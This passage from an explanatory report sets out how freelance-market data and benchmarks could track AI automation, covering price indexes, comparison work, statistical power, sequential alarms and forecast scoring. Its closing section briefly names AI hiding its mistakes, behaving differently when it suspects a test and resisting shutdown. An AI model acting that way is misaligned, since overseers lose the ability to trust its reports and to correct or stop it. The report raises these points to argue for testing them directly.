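P is the number of postings for the task, C is the number for the comparison work, and 0 and 1 denote the base and current periods. If postings for the task fall from 400 to 340 while those for the comparison work fall from 10,000 to 9,500, R is about −0.11, a fall of 10.5 percent relative to the comparison work.

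The second measure is a price index that holds the mix of job types fixed, so that a change in the mix isn't counted as a change in price. Suppose half the writing jobs in the base period were short articles at $50 and half were long ones at $200. Short articles then drop to $45 and to a tenth of all jobs, while long ones stay at $200. The average price rises by 48 percent, from $125 to $184.50, even though neither type became more expensive. An index that keeps the original half-and-half weights and averages the changes in log prices falls by about 5 percent. The evaluator should sort jobs by the amount of work described, such as the number of words, because sorting them by budget would put a discounted long article among the short ones.

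Bids per job would show how many freelancers compete for the work, but AI is making bids easier to produce. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*, a record kept by a site that tracks companies' terms, Upwork now lets some invited users connect AI agents that can draft proposals and job posts. These terms took effect on June 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Content from the agents must carry a label, so Upwork could count labeled and unlabeled bids separately.

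The fill rate is the share of postings that lead to a hire within a fixed time, such as 30 days. Without a time limit, recent postings would have a lower rate because clients have had less time to hire. If the fill rate falls for only one task, some clients may be posting jobs and then using AI to do the work instead of hiring.

The last measure is the share of postings that ask someone to repair AI's work. A classifier that read the full description would miss fewer of these than a search for phrases such as "AI error", and it could record what had gone wrong. But these jobs are rare. If they make up 1 percent of the postings for a task that gets 400 a month, there are only four, and chance alone would typically change that number by half. The evaluator would have to combine tasks or wait a year to see a trend.

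### Choosing comparison work before seeing the results

An evaluator who chooses the comparison group after looking at the data can make the same fall look large or small, as the estimates for software jobs showed. Evaluators should therefore publish the groups, and the rule for changing them, before the tracking starts.

Evaluators could choose comparison tasks more reliably from benchmark results than from exposure scores. They could pick perhaps 20 tasks on which AI fails nearly every test job and whose postings had followed the same seasonal pattern as the tracked work. Matching the tracked work's share of new clients would also help, because otherwise a loss of search traffic could look like an effect of AI.

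Some comparison tasks will stop being suitable, as data entry did. Evaluators might remove a task once AI completes a fifth of its test jobs, and use chain linking to continue the series without it. But a task can lose postings before AI reaches that threshold, so evaluators should also report how the result changes when they leave out each comparison task in turn.

### Testing AI on the jobs that clients post

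Benchmark runs would show whether AI can do a task, whether or not clients have switched to it, but existing benchmarks cover too few tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of the occupations include even one task with at least five test questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It also left out benchmarks that the best models had already mastered, which makes coverage look lower.

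Evaluators can build tests from real freelance jobs or from new tasks based on common types of freelance work. *UpBench* (2025) uses 322 real Upwork jobs, most of them simple and clearly defined. *Tendem* (2026) chose common categories from Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com and paid practitioners to write new tasks in them, with clear standards for success and no personal information. Real jobs are better evidence of what clients want, but evaluators need permission to use the clients' files. New tasks avoid that problem, though the practitioners who write them may make them neater than real work.

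*Tendem* also compared AI with freelancers newly hired on Upwork for each task. The researchers didn't tell the freelancers whether to use AI, so some of the human results may have been partly produced by AI. According to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*, Upwork's terms allow freelancers to use generative AI but forbid them to present its output as their own original work, particularly if the client has banned AI. An evaluator who wants a purely human standard would have to use work from before 2022 or watch the freelancers as they do the tasks.

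Suppose the evaluator tests 50 tasks with 20 jobs each. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 per job for past work, so at that price the 1,000 jobs would cost about $41,000. Judging is the larger expense, since three people spending half an hour each on every result would need 1,500 hours per AI system. The evaluator might therefore run the full set once a year and a smaller part every quarter.

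Testing AI on twenty jobs gives only a rough success rate. If it succeeds on ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Twenty jobs are still enough to distinguish tasks AI nearly always fails from those it usually completes, and retesting the same jobs makes improvements easier to see.

Most of the jobs should stay the same from year to year, because clients stop posting work that AI can do. A smaller set of recent postings would show whether the old jobs still resemble what clients buy. The judges should score every result by both the professional's standard and the client's.

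### How large does a fall have to be?

If postings arrive independently, chance typically moves a count of *N* by about √N. For 400 postings a month that is 20, or 5 percent. A comparison between two months includes the chance error of both, so its error is

√(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 7 percent.

For a task with 400 postings a month, a 10 percent fall is hard to distinguish from chance. Even with no change in demand, a fall at least that large would appear in about 7 percent of comparisons, or for nearly 30 of 400 such tasks every month. If each of Vollna's 2.2 million postings counted toward one of 400 tasks, the average task would have about 460 a month, and many would have far fewer.

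With 1,200 postings a quarter, the error drops to about 4 percent, and only two or three of the 400 tasks would show a 10 percent fall by chance. But quarterly figures are slower to show a real fall, since one that begins in March will hardly affect the figure for January to March.

Real postings vary more than this. One agency may post 50 jobs in a day, and Stephany and colleagues describe dips in the OLI around Christmas and in summer. An evaluator can estimate the extra variation from how much each task moved relative to the comparison work in earlier years. The last column below assumes that it doubles the error:

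| Postings in each period | Chance error of the change | Smallest fall that is likely to be detected | The same with twice the error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 14% | 33% | 55% |
| 400 | 7% | 18% | 33% |
| 1,200 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 4,800 | 2% | 6% | 11% |

"Likely" here means a four-in-five chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level, for one task chosen in advance. The comparison work also adds some error, but very little if it has 10,000 postings a month.

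### Alarms and forecasts

An evaluator who repeats the usual significance test every month will eventually get a false alarm. Li ran a common version, a test at the 5 percent level repeated with every new observation, on data in which nothing had changed. It raised an alarm in 75 percent of cases.

Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that, without any change in demand, a task's postings are equally likely to be above or below their normal level each month, whatever happened before. An imaginary gambler starts with $1, which grows by half after each month below normal and shrinks by half after each month above it. The average gain is zero, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often evaluators check. An alarm set at $20 would go off after eight low months in a row, which would turn $1 into about $26.

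To keep the chance of any false alarm across 50 tasks below 5 percent, the evaluator should raise an alarm for a task only when its gambler reaches $1,000. With these bets that would take 18 low months in a row, although bets that account for the size of each fall would usually get there faster. An evaluator could use two levels, starting an investigation at $20 and making a public announcement at $1,000. Over the whole life of the system, the lower level would produce at most two or three false investigations on average. However, the guarantee fails if something like a recession keeps postings low for months, so the comparison work is still needed. If the classifier audit raises an alarm at about the same time as a gambler does, the evaluator should suspect the classifier first.

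The evaluator would test whether the signals are useful by making forecasts. Before each quarter's data arrive, the evaluator would publish forecasts such as "there is a 70 percent chance that relative postings for short video edits will fall by at least 15 percent within a year". Each would be graded by its *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70 percent forecast would score 0.09 if postings fell that far and 0.49 if they didn't. If such falls happen 20 percent of the time, someone who always says 20 percent averages 0.16, so a useful system has to average less than that.

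The same method can test whether adding freelance market data to benchmarks improves predictions of AI capability. The evaluator would make two sets of forecasts of AI's next benchmark results, one using only earlier benchmark results and the other also using postings, prices and repair jobs. If the second set doesn't score better after a few years, the market data aren't helping to predict capability. The evaluator could also test the opposite direction by forecasting postings from benchmark gains, estimating the delays as described earlier.

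### Reading the signals together

| Benchmark result | Demand | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Clients haven't switched, or checking AI's work costs too much | Pay some clients to try AI on their next job |
| Up | Down | AI is replacing freelancers | Whether former clients are paying for AI |
| Up | Up | AI makes the work cheaper or creates more of it | Whether the jobs have changed |
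| Flat | Down | Another cause, a classifier error, or clients accepting lower quality | The classifier, then the comparison work, then former clients |
| Flat | Flat, with falling prices | Clients are bargaining harder, or freelancers are working faster | Hours billed for standard jobs |
| Flat | Flat, with more repair jobs | More clients are trying AI before it is good enough | Which tools they used and what went wrong |

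Falling demand with a flat benchmark is the most important case to investigate, because the tests might have missed something that shows up in the market. Most false alarms will also be cases of this kind. Re-sorting the fixed set of postings takes little time, so it makes sense to do that before interviewing anyone. If the data still show a fall in demand, the evaluator can ask former clients whether they would have accepted the AI results that the judges rejected.

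### Fake postings, interested partners and disappearing work

A small series would be easy to manipulate. Forty fake postings would add 10 percent to a task that gets 400 a month, and an AI agent could draft them in minutes. Few people have a reason to do this now, but more would if investors or regulators began to act on the figures. The evaluator could limit how much any one client counts and check whether paid contracts rise and fall with postings, since faking contracts costs money. AI developers might also train their models on the test jobs, so the evaluator should keep most of those jobs private.

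The platform would have a stake in the results. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that platforms tend to publish statistics selectively, and that publicly traded companies may face legal limits on what they can release. All six researchers on the joint OpenAI–Upwork study worked for one of the two companies. Their figures may still be accurate, but a company might be slow to publish a series that showed its business disappearing. An agreement with the platform should fix the measures and release dates in advance and let the evaluator publish regardless of the result. If the platform withholds a series, the evaluator should report that it is missing. Data from a second platform would help identify changes caused by one company's decisions.

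Even with honest data, postings become a weaker signal as AI takes over a task, because there are fewer of them to count. If a task drops from 400 postings a month to 100, the error of a monthly comparison doubles to 14 percent, and at 25 postings it reaches 28 percent. The remaining clients may also be unusual, such as those whose contracts forbid AI. Once nearly all the others have left, even a much better model can't reduce postings much further. The evaluator should drop a task from the market index when its postings fall below a set minimum, but keep running the benchmark on the task's old jobs.

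### Abilities that clients don't buy

Some of the abilities that matter most for AI safety would never appear in this system. One is AI research, since AI that could do all of it might speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over 60 tasks in this work, including watching a training run for problems and keeping large groups of computers working. It rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for full autonomy, though Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. No freelance platform could supply a better measure, because AI companies do this work internally, on secret models and code. Upwork has a category for machine learning, but success at building a shop's recommendation system is weak evidence that AI could run a frontier laboratory.

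Illegal or dangerous work is also missing from these markets. MTurk, for example, bans illegal content, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is unlikely to advertise for it under a verified account. Upwork's information security category could provide indirect evidence about AI's cyber skills, because finding a weakness to fix it takes some of the same skills as finding one to exploit. However, a fall in those postings wouldn't show whether AI could carry out a whole attack against people trying to stop it.

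Clients also don't hire an AI to hide its mistakes, behave differently when it suspects a test, or resist being shut down. If an AI did any of these things during an ordinary job, the client might never notice and would have no reason to post a different job. An evaluator has to test for such behavior directly, because steady demand for freelancers wouldn't be evidence that it was absent.
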